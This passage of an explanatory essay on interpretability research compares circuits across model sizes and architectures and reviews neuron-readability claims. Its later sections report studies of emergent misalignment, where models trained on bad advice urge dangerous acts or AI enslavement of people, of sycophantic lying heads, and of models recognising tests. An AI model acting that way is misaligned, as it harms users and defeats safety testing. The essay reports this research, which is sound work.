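The most interesting heads were "correct letter" heads. Other heads bring information about the right answer's text to the end of the prompt, and the correct letter heads use it to attend to the matching letter, which they copy to the output. Researchers familiar with small models might have expected a different algorithm, closer to an induction head, in which the model attaches each letter to the text that follows it, attends to the right text and reads off the letter.

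The explanation of these heads is incomplete. Lieberum and colleagues could compress what a head uses to choose a letter into three dimensions without hurting its performance on ordinary questions. These dimensions seemed to encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item". Replacing the labels A, B, C and D with random capitals doesn't change an item's place, but the compressed version then recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

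### Pythia's changing heads

A better test of recurrence needs models of different sizes that can all do the same task. The Pythia models suit this because they share a design and training data, and their developers saved copies throughout training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). They chose four tasks simple enough for small models, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

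They examined one task closely. Given "When Ana and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Ana". It does so in three steps:

1. Induction heads, joined in most of the models by "duplicate-token" heads, detect that "Tom" has appeared twice.
2. Another group of heads uses this information to direct later attention away from "Tom".
3. "Name-mover" heads attend to "Ana" and copy it to the output, while "copy-suppression" heads make "Tom" less likely.

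Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over this function, and the model's performance stayed stable.

To test whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers compared the effect of disabling the heads proposed for each step with that of disabling every head that could influence the same result. The proposed heads generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and those in the last step for more than 70%. These shares stayed fairly steady as individual heads changed and were also high in the larger models.

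The smallest model that learned the task had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although the larger ones did. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and number of components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues caution that they tested only one family of models on easy tasks. Harder tasks may have more possible solutions, so models of different sizes would have more ways to differ.

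### Algorithm, component and location

A circuit found in a small model can recur in a larger one in some respects and not others. The two models may share an algorithm (the steps that produce the answer), a kind of component (a type of part defined by what it does, such as a name-mover head), or a location (the particular head or layer that does the job).

A circuit's exact location is the property least likely to carry over to a larger model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 6 to do the same thing in two models. Layers could still correspond. To check whether they do, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads depend on, in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size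 had nine versions trained from different random starts.

These heads appeared in all the models after around 2 billion tokens of training, but often in different layers. In the smallest model, they usually formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the random starting weights. This type of head therefore recurred more reliably than its location, even between models that differed only in those weights. However, Trott measured where the heads attended and did not test whether the models relied on them.

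The same kind of component can also use a different algorithm. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second type of induction head in GPT-2. In this type, an earlier head finds the previous "Ada" and copies its position in the text, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Both types predict "Lovelace", but a researcher who knew only the first would look for the wrong connections between heads.

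The Pythia study is the best evidence that the same algorithm can recur in larger models, though its details can vary between models. In the older GPT-2, copy-suppression heads made the correct name less likely, whereas in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one. For induction heads, the evidence from large models is only that the same kind of component recurs, because researchers had traced the full algorithm only in small models.

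*What, Where, and How* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two code models. The same concepts had dedicated circuits in both, but the models processed them in different layers and built up the circuits differently. Researchers may therefore be able to use a small model to decide which circuits to look for in a large one, but they still have to locate those circuits in the large model.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

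Finding a circuit again in a large model takes a lot of computation. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict it from a smaller model's circuit. They tested Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with some further experiments on GPT-2. The method has four steps:

1. A standard technique scores each attention head and neuron layer in the small model by its importance to a task. The 1-billion-parameter Llama has 528 of these components and the 3-billion one has 700.
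2. A table of weights W converts the 528 scores s into 700 predicted scores, ŝ = sW.
3. An S-shaped curve turns each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1. The large model runs on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, in which a crucial detail is different. Each component's activation becomes m × normal + (1 − m) × corrupted.
4. Training adjusts W until this mixture gives nearly the same output as the normal prompt.

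For example, a predicted score of 2 gives an m of about 0.88. If the component's activation is 10 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the mixture uses 8.8. Training minimises

loss = D(normal, mixed) + λ × average m

where D measures the difference between the two sets of output probabilities. The second term penalises keeping too many components, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

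To test a prediction, the researchers kept only the components with the highest predicted scores and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

where each term is performance on the task. They averaged this over circuits of different sizes. A score of 0 means that the circuits did no better than the fully corrupted model, and 1 means that they matched the full model. An untrained, random W scored about 0.25.

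In the hardest test, W learned from five tasks and then had to predict the circuit for a sixth. These are the results for Llama-3 from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters:

| Task | Direct search in the larger model | Prediction from the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Easy science questions | 0.52 | 0.47 |
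| Hard science questions | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The prediction beat the direct search on average, but mainly because the direct search did badly at arithmetic, where a random W scored about the same. Shao and colleagues suggest that such searches work better in smaller models, which would give the prediction a cleaner starting point. Yet the direct search averaged 0.73 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so size alone can't explain its poor results in the 3-billion-parameter one.

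Results for the other pairs were worse. The table again shows averages for tasks that W had not seen, and the Qwen figures leave out addition.

| Models | Size ratio | Direct search | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 3 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 8 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 3 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 6 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
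| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 2 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 2.8 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2, small to large | 6.2 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The researchers conclude that transfer weakens as the gap in size grows. Transfer does fall sharply relative to the direct search from the 3-billion to the 8-billion Llama, but mainly because the direct search got much better, while the prediction's own score hardly changed. Predicting the 8-billion model from the 3-billion one also worked less well than predicting it from the 1-billion one, even though the 3-billion model is closer in size. Model family seems to matter at least as much as the size ratio.

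For Qwen, the predictions were barely better than chance. On multiple choice, the best Qwen predictions reached 28% to 33% of the direct search's score, but a random W would have reached 22% to 25%. On the name-choosing task, the prediction from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium scored 0.25, compared with 1.42 for a direct search, even though researchers first described the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small.

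Where the method worked, it used information from the small model. Shuffling the small model's scores lowered the multiple-choice result for the first Llama pair from 0.48 to 0.27. But on easy science questions the result fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, so W had also learned which parts of the larger model are generally useful. Matching components by their relative depth scored 0.25 on every task, which is more evidence against shared locations.

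The Llama results therefore support some correspondence between components. They do not test whether the two models use the same algorithm, because W predicts which components matter, not what they compute. The small model is also not enough to make the prediction by itself, because training W requires running the larger model on thousands of prompts. The method saves computation only if researchers reuse W for many other tasks.

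### Comparisons at 70 billion parameters

Few studies compare circuits in models much larger than these. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama with a 70-billion one. It paired parts whose activations were correlated, then measured overlap as the number of connections the two circuits shared divided by the number found in either. The overlap was 0.82 for modular arithmetic, 0.74 for factual questions and 0.67 for a third, less algorithmic task. Between GPT-2 and Llama, the figures were 0.68, 0.49 and 0.38.

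This is encouraging for research within one family, but pairing parts by their activations ignores their location and probably raises the overlap. Overlap is also hard to interpret because circuits vary even within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. In one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one task variant's circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, but another variant's circuit scored only 39% on the same examples. A circuit may therefore fail to transfer to a larger model because of the prompts rather than the model's size.

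Some of the differences between circuits come from the search used to find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits for subject-verb agreement from five models, using sentences with common and rare words. Circuits for different word frequencies differed about as much as circuits from separate samples at the same frequency. Although their connections varied, the circuits kept about 90% of the models' accuracy.

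Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, is closer to safety researchers' concerns. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identified attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying, and tested them in five models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. Removing part of these heads' signal raised sycophantic agreement from 10.5% to 100% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 27 percentage points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

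A cruder test, which fixed the heads at their average output, gave a different result at the largest size. It disrupted the behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model but not in the 70-billion one. The study attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the larger model can do the same job. If so, the same kind of component recurs, but a standard method for showing that it matters no longer works. OpenAI's researchers used the same kind of ablation to show that their sparse circuits were necessary.

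### Mechanisms that recur but lose importance

Induction heads turned out to matter less in larger models than early evidence suggested. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates. For a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, these heads represent something like "translate into French". Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind of head from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured how well the models learned from ten examples.

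Some attention heads act as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so the researchers left these in place when testing either kind. In the smallest model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads did similar damage. In models with more than about 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did serious damage. A researcher who studied only the smallest model would have overestimated the role of induction heads in the others.

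Most of the disagreement with the 2022 study comes from different definitions of in-context learning. By the older measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less so as size increased. Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the more complex function-vector one.

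Finding a mechanism in a model does not show that the model depends on it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added repeated random sequences to the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. The induction heads became more active, but the models did not consistently get better at learning from examples. Removing the strongest induction heads harmed models trained only on natural text the most. In the others, the extra induction activity seems to have been spread across heads that could replace one another.

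Circuits can also fail to transfer between models of similar size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits for the same tasks in three models with about 1 billion parameters and different architectures. If this is also true of models with 70 billion parameters or more, a circuit found in Llama would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4, and researchers would have to analyse each system separately. The study suggests looking instead for regularities shared by a class of models.

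### The distance to a frontier system

The sizes of the leading models are secret, so the last column below compares the largest model in each study with a hypothetical frontier system of one trillion parameters.

| Study | Models compared | Ratio tested | Ratio remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trott | 14 million to 410 million | 29 | 2,400 |
| Tigges and colleagues (name-choosing task) | 160 million to 2.8 billion | 18 | 360 |
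| Yin and Steinhardt | 70 million to 7 billion | 100 | 140 |
| Shao and colleagues (Llama-3) | 1 billion to 8 billion | 8 | 125 |
| *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction* | 7 billion to 70 billion | 10 | 14 |
| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | 2 billion to 70 billion | 35 | 14 |

The evidence that an algorithm stays the same covers an 18-fold increase in model size. Reaching the assumed frontier system takes a further 360-fold increase, which is about twice as far on a logarithmic scale. That system is about 8,500 times the size of GPT-1. Yin and Steinhardt saw the role of induction heads change between 70 million and just over 1 billion parameters, so similar changes could easily occur over a 360-fold increase.

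The change might slow at larger sizes. Some researchers expect better models to converge on similar internal representations, and Trott found that pairs of larger models developed their previous-token heads on more similar schedules. If this trend continues, a 70-billion-parameter model may resemble a frontier system more closely than a 70-million-parameter model resembles a 7-billion-parameter one. But Trott's largest model had only 410 million parameters, and the finding was about when the heads formed, not how the models used them.

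Parameter counts also don't capture differences in design or training. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, finds that the type of attention a model uses affects its circuits more than the model's size does. The Pythia models were trained only to predict text, while frontier systems also undergo reinforcement learning, which could strengthen, rearrange or replace the circuits that pretraining produced.

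## Whether size or architecture makes a network hard to read

Researchers usually expect larger models to be harder to interpret. A larger network can spread one computation over more components and keep spare copies of it, so removing any one part has less effect and reveals less. This is one reason so much interpretability research uses small models. In 2026, two researchers separately argued that a network's architecture (the kinds of parts it has and how they connect) matters more than its size.

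### Attention heads that share keys and values

Venkatesh made the argument about attention. In multi-head attention, the older design, every head computes its own queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which determine what it copies. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with several other heads. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads in each layer but only 4 sets of keys and values, so seven heads use each set.

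Developers adopted the shared design to save memory. A model generating text stores the keys and values of every earlier token, and sharing them among seven heads cuts that storage to a seventh. Venkatesh notes that most deployed frontier models now use this design or something similar. The Pythia models, which several studies in the previous section relied on, use the older design.

Venkatesh compared three sizes of Pythia with three sizes of Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. The models had to choose the right name in sentences like the one about Ana and Tom, continue a repeated random sequence, and recall facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh removed attention heads one by one, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. A low number of removed heads means that the model depends on only a few heads for that task. Venkatesh ran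 the fact test twice, once on facts that every model in the family knew and once on all the facts that the model being tested knew.

| Model | Choosing a name | Repeated sequence | Facts the whole family knows | Facts this model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
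| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in one or two heads, while multi-head attention spreads them over tens to hundreds. This fits the results on the facts that each family shares, but it fits the other results less well. Breaking the circuit took only two to five head removals in Pythia on the name task, and six in the larger Qwen models on repeated sequences. (Pythia-160M did worse than chance on those sequences, so it had no working circuit to break.) For Pythia-6.9B, the number of heads fell from 93 to 4 when Venkatesh switched to another set of facts, so the measure depends heavily on the questions as well as the network.

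### Attention type or model family

The numbers for the two families are also counts of different things. According to Venkatesh, removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen disrupts every query head that uses it. The six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore have affected up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. By this count, the Qwen circuit for repeated sequences may be more spread out than the Pythia one. On facts, one removal in Qwen2.5-7B affects seven query heads, far fewer than 93 but more than 4.

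In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Removing it might damage the model's basic processing of text, which would ruin almost any task. Venkatesh found that removing a random middle-layer head did no harm on the name task, but this doesn't show that the first-layer head is specific to the task. A better check would be whether the model can still predict ordinary text without the first-layer head. Even if that head is specific, knowing that a model needs it to name the capital of France doesn't show where the model stores "Paris" or how it retrieves it.

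The larger problem is that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ not only in attention but also in training data, tokenizers and training procedures, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The fact test also differed, with Pythia completing a sentence and Qwen answering a question. A proper test would compare matched models trained with and without shared keys and values, as Venkatesh recommends. Other evidence also suggests that attention type only partly explains the differences between model families. Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 both use grouped-query attention, yet Shao and colleagues could predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's much better in Llama than in Qwen.

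The study's comparisons within a family are stronger because they avoid most of these problems. They show no steady relation between a model's size and how concentrated its circuit is, at least up to 7 billion parameters. The number of heads rose with size on repeated sequences, stayed at one for names and facts in Qwen, and fell and then rose for names in Pythia.

Size did change where the important heads were. On the name task, the crucial head is in the last layer of the smallest Qwen model and the first layer of the other two. For facts, it is in the fifth layer of the smallest model and the first layer of the others. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer reduced accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the others. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the evidence for the smallest model is inconsistent.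 Breaking its recall of facts takes one removal according to the results table and eight according to the discussion. Someone who studied only that model would have looked for the crucial head in the wrong layer of the larger models, even though all three share a design.

### Why InceptionV1 looked tangled

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes a broader argument, about neurons. He works at the interpretability startup Goodfire and calls the essay a "working hypothesis". It revises some of his earlier conclusions about InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories.

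InceptionV1 was the standard model in early circuits research. It contains the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) also described a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Superposition, the idea that networks overlap concepts when they run short of neurons, became the leading explanation. It led much of the field to conclude that researchers had to untangle a network with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder before they could study it.

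Cammarata now blames weak tools and faults in InceptionV1's design. Researchers had studied its neurons by feature visualization, in which an optimizer adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) explains how this could mislead. The training photographs contained many cats and dogs, so the optimizer tended to add whiskers and fur, and people concluded that the neuron detected animals. Cammarata's team made the artificial images activate the network more like real photographs do, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron. They found that the cat-and-car neuron responded to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and a jet of flame, and that round shapes suppressed it.

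The dog neurons were also given a new explanation after the team traced their connections and removed some of them. According to 高, the team concluded that the neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, which is as true of a car seen from the front as of a dog. Cammarata says that this circuit was the only example of its kind he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published one.

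The team also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer are easy to interpret. This comparison is better controlled than the one between Pythia and Qwen, where the training data also changed.

Both the change in architecture and better tools contributed to the improvement from almost none to nearly all. Cammarata retrained the original design, which helps separate the two effects. Its deep layers were still messy, so better tools did not solve the whole problem. He found that even the least readable neurons had spread into reasonable neighbouring concepts, but his own team judged what counted as reasonable.

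### What a smaller network leaves out

If superposition occurs because a network runs out of neurons, the neurons in smaller networks should be more tangled. Cammarata trained versions of the redesigned network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, so a small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

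In a more severe test, Cammarata reduced a single layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, the layer has no residual stream around it, so information cannot bypass it. All ten neurons were readable. One "curves and loops" neuron replaced ten earlier curve detectors, each of which had responded to a different angle.

The toy network from the first section, by contrast, overlapped five concepts in two dimensions. But its task was to rebuild all five values separately, so merging two concepts into a broader one would have counted as an error. A network that classifies photographs can often merge them, because recognising a car may not require the exact angle of a curve. The toy network shows that superposition can happen when a task rewards it, but not how often real tasks reward it.

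If Cammarata is right, a weak model is a simplified version of a stronger one. That would support research on weak models, but there would still be limits to what they can show. For example, finding a single neuron for cars in a small network doesn't show how a larger one distinguishes a taxi from a police car. The results also come from image classifiers, whose task is much narrower than predicting text.

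### Reading neurons in language models

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron's activation in a modern language model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he treats each sign, which he calls a pole, separately. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. He did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

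Earlier results were much worse. In 2023, Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. In the same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise to 90% therefore reflects different models, better tools and a new way of counting, and the essay doesn't show how much each contributed.

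How one counts a neuron's jobs matters a lot. A neuron's strongest activations usually have a clear theme, while its weak ones cover a wider range. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. He also found that an automatic tool had wrongly assigned this neuron unrelated jobs, because it used only the preceding text when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. He warns against treating the percentages as precise.

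*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer measurements of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that its neurons are divided into groups called experts and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Tigges also led the study of Pythia's circuits in the previous section, and Cammarata is a co-author of the new paper.

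The researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. This suggests that a neuron's strong activations, where its meaning is clearest, account for most of its contribution to the model's performance. To find what those activations do, they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how its output affects later ones, then grouped these patterns. Most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the others.

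AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used the descriptions to predict when each neuron would fire. The model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely contains anything close to what a neuron responds to. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, even a vague description such as "places in the western US" could do well. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with token-by-token predictions based on its description. This repaired some of the damage from removing the neuron, 73% of the most the researchers thought such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

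### Support from outside Goodfire and objections

Goodfire has a commercial interest in optimism about interpretability because it is developing what it calls intentional design, which relies on interpretability research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes outside tests of the findings more valuable, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

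Some of these tests support the less ambitious part of the claim, that individual neurons are worth studying. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the Gospel writer John and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but adds "John" in both cases.

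Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping concepts in the residual stream but not in the neurons, a position between Cammarata's and the older view. The stream has much less room than the neurons do. In GPT-1, for example, there are 48 times as many neurons as residual channels. If Linsefors is right, most neurons could have clear meanings while the connections between them remained confusing, because those connections run through the crowded stream. Anthropic's interference weights would be consistent with this.

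Others doubt that the essay changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects several reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Hilton, who wrote ARC's account of AlgZoo, said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

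Hilton's estimate is compatible with many neurons being readable, because ARC's standard for understanding is much stricter. ARC's own descriptions of neurons in the 432-parameter network did not meet it. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken the essay too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### How many neurons each prediction needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) is the most direct test of size. It measured how many neurons 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, had to keep active on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the rise in Goodfire's experiment. The results below exclude mixture-of-experts models.

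| Family | Smallest and largest model | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

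In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each prediction, but that does not necessarily make them easier to read. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the total number of neurons grew from about 37,000 to about 1.3 million. The number involved in each prediction therefore rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction by the largest model could involve 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect one-line description.

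This supports the usual view that larger models are harder to read, although the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Model family also matters, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons per token than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. As with Pythia and Qwen, that difference could come from architecture, training data or both.

The study qualifies Goodfire's 7.8% figure, which leaves out one expert that is active on every token. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12% were enough. The study does not test Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main job, but inneratom-ai plans to examine that claim separately.

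### Choosing a research model by its design

Relying on one research model can mislead a field. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years on tools for untangling networks partly because of faults in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that made networks in general look less readable than they are. An unusual design can also make networks look more readable than they are. OpenAI's sparse models are readable because almost all their weights are zero, so their clear circuits are poor evidence that the circuits of dense models are equally clear.

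Researchers can avoid some of these problems without using a large model. Qwen2.5-0.5B is only slightly larger than the biggest Pythia model in Trott's study, but its attention heads share keys and values, as they do in most deployed systems. It would be a better choice for studying how such heads behave. Pythia is still useful for studying how circuits develop during training.

Routers are another design feature that an ordinary small model lacks. inneratom-ai found that neurons inside experts looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from how the tokens were grouped. A researcher who compared a small model without experts to a large one with them could easily mistake this grouping effect for an effect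 of size. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether the grouping effect occurs in the model that Goodfire studied.

Researchers could separate the effects of size and design by training a small and a large model with each kind of attention, using the same text and tokenizer for all four. If the circuits spread out with size under both designs, size would be a likely cause. If they stayed concentrated only in the models that share keys and values, Venkatesh's explanation would have much stronger support. The models could be small enough to train with little compute, since the change Venkatesh reports in Qwen occurs between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

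## Which behaviours a model must be capable of before they can be studied

A well-chosen architecture doesn't help if the model lacks the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. OpenAI's sparse transformers only predict short stretches of Python, so researchers can't use them to study how models refuse requests or deceive people. The smaller Chinchilla models likewise had no circuit for answering multiple-choice questions by letter.

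Researchers can train a small model to show some behaviours it otherwise lacks. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The method works much better for some behaviours than for others.

### Emergent misalignment in very small models

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows from training on narrow bad data. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) when they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes answered unrelated questions with dangerous advice or said that AIs should enslave people. The researchers' main open model had 32 billion parameters, and about a third of its answers were incoherent after this training. This is a problem for research because a damaged model can produce alarming text by accident.

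Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports instead of insecure code. A judge model scored each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was reasonably coherent. In the best of the new models, up to 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent.

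The smallest model in the emergent misalignment study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters, only about four times as many as GPT-1, but it is far more capable. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the pretrained version a score of 47.5% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-3's. The study could not have used GPT-1, which did not answer open-ended questions well enough for anyone to judge its values. The result therefore shows that emergent misalignment can occur in a small model, but it does not show that it can occur in one as weak as GPT-1.

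Turner and colleagues also found how little training the behaviour needs. They froze a 14-billion-parameter model and added a rank-1 adapter to a single weight matrix W:

W′ = W + b·aᵀ

For an input h, the adapter computes one number, a·h, and adds that multiple of a direction b, which is the same for every input, to the output. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, ordinary training can change 70 million weights, while the adapter has only 19,000. The adapter was enough to make the model broadly misaligned. Partway through training, b rotated abruptly, and the researchers linked this to a sudden change in behaviour.

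In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used nine such adapters. Six contributed to general misalignment, and two only to bad advice on the subject of the training data. The researchers also extracted a "misalignment direction" from one model's activations. Removing this direction from other versions of the model, including ones trained on different data, greatly reduced their misalignment too.

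Both analyses used the 14-billion-parameter model. The behaviour also occurs in the half-billion-parameter model, but most of what researchers know about its mechanism comes from the model 28 times as large.

Versions of a model that share a direction might still use different circuits to produce it or act on it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes up this question with three model organisms, each trained on one kind of bad advice. Each organism answered 168 questions from outside its training subject eight times, which gave 1,344 answers per organism. The study also took pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured

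ΔS = preference for the misaligned answer after training − the same preference before training

where the preference is the difference between the two answers' log-likelihoods.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Average ΔS, 50 discovery pairs | Average ΔS, 10 validation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 26.8% | 0.448 | 0.290 |
| Financial advice | 34.5% | 0.470 | 0.296 |
| Sports | 27.3% | 0.412 | 0.290 |

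The financial organism showed a slightly larger shift than the medical organism, even though the medical organism wrote all the fixed answers. This suggests that the organisms acquired something more general than a tendency to give bad medical advice. However, the shifts were about a third smaller on the validation pairs, and there were only ten of those. The similar scores make a shared circuit plausible, but the three models could also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

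### Recognising a test

A model that behaves well only when it is being tested would make safety tests misleading. Researchers therefore want to know when models can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Researchers can use a linear probe to check whether a model internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at one layer. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum is high for tests and low for ordinary use, then try the probe on new texts. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary text. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

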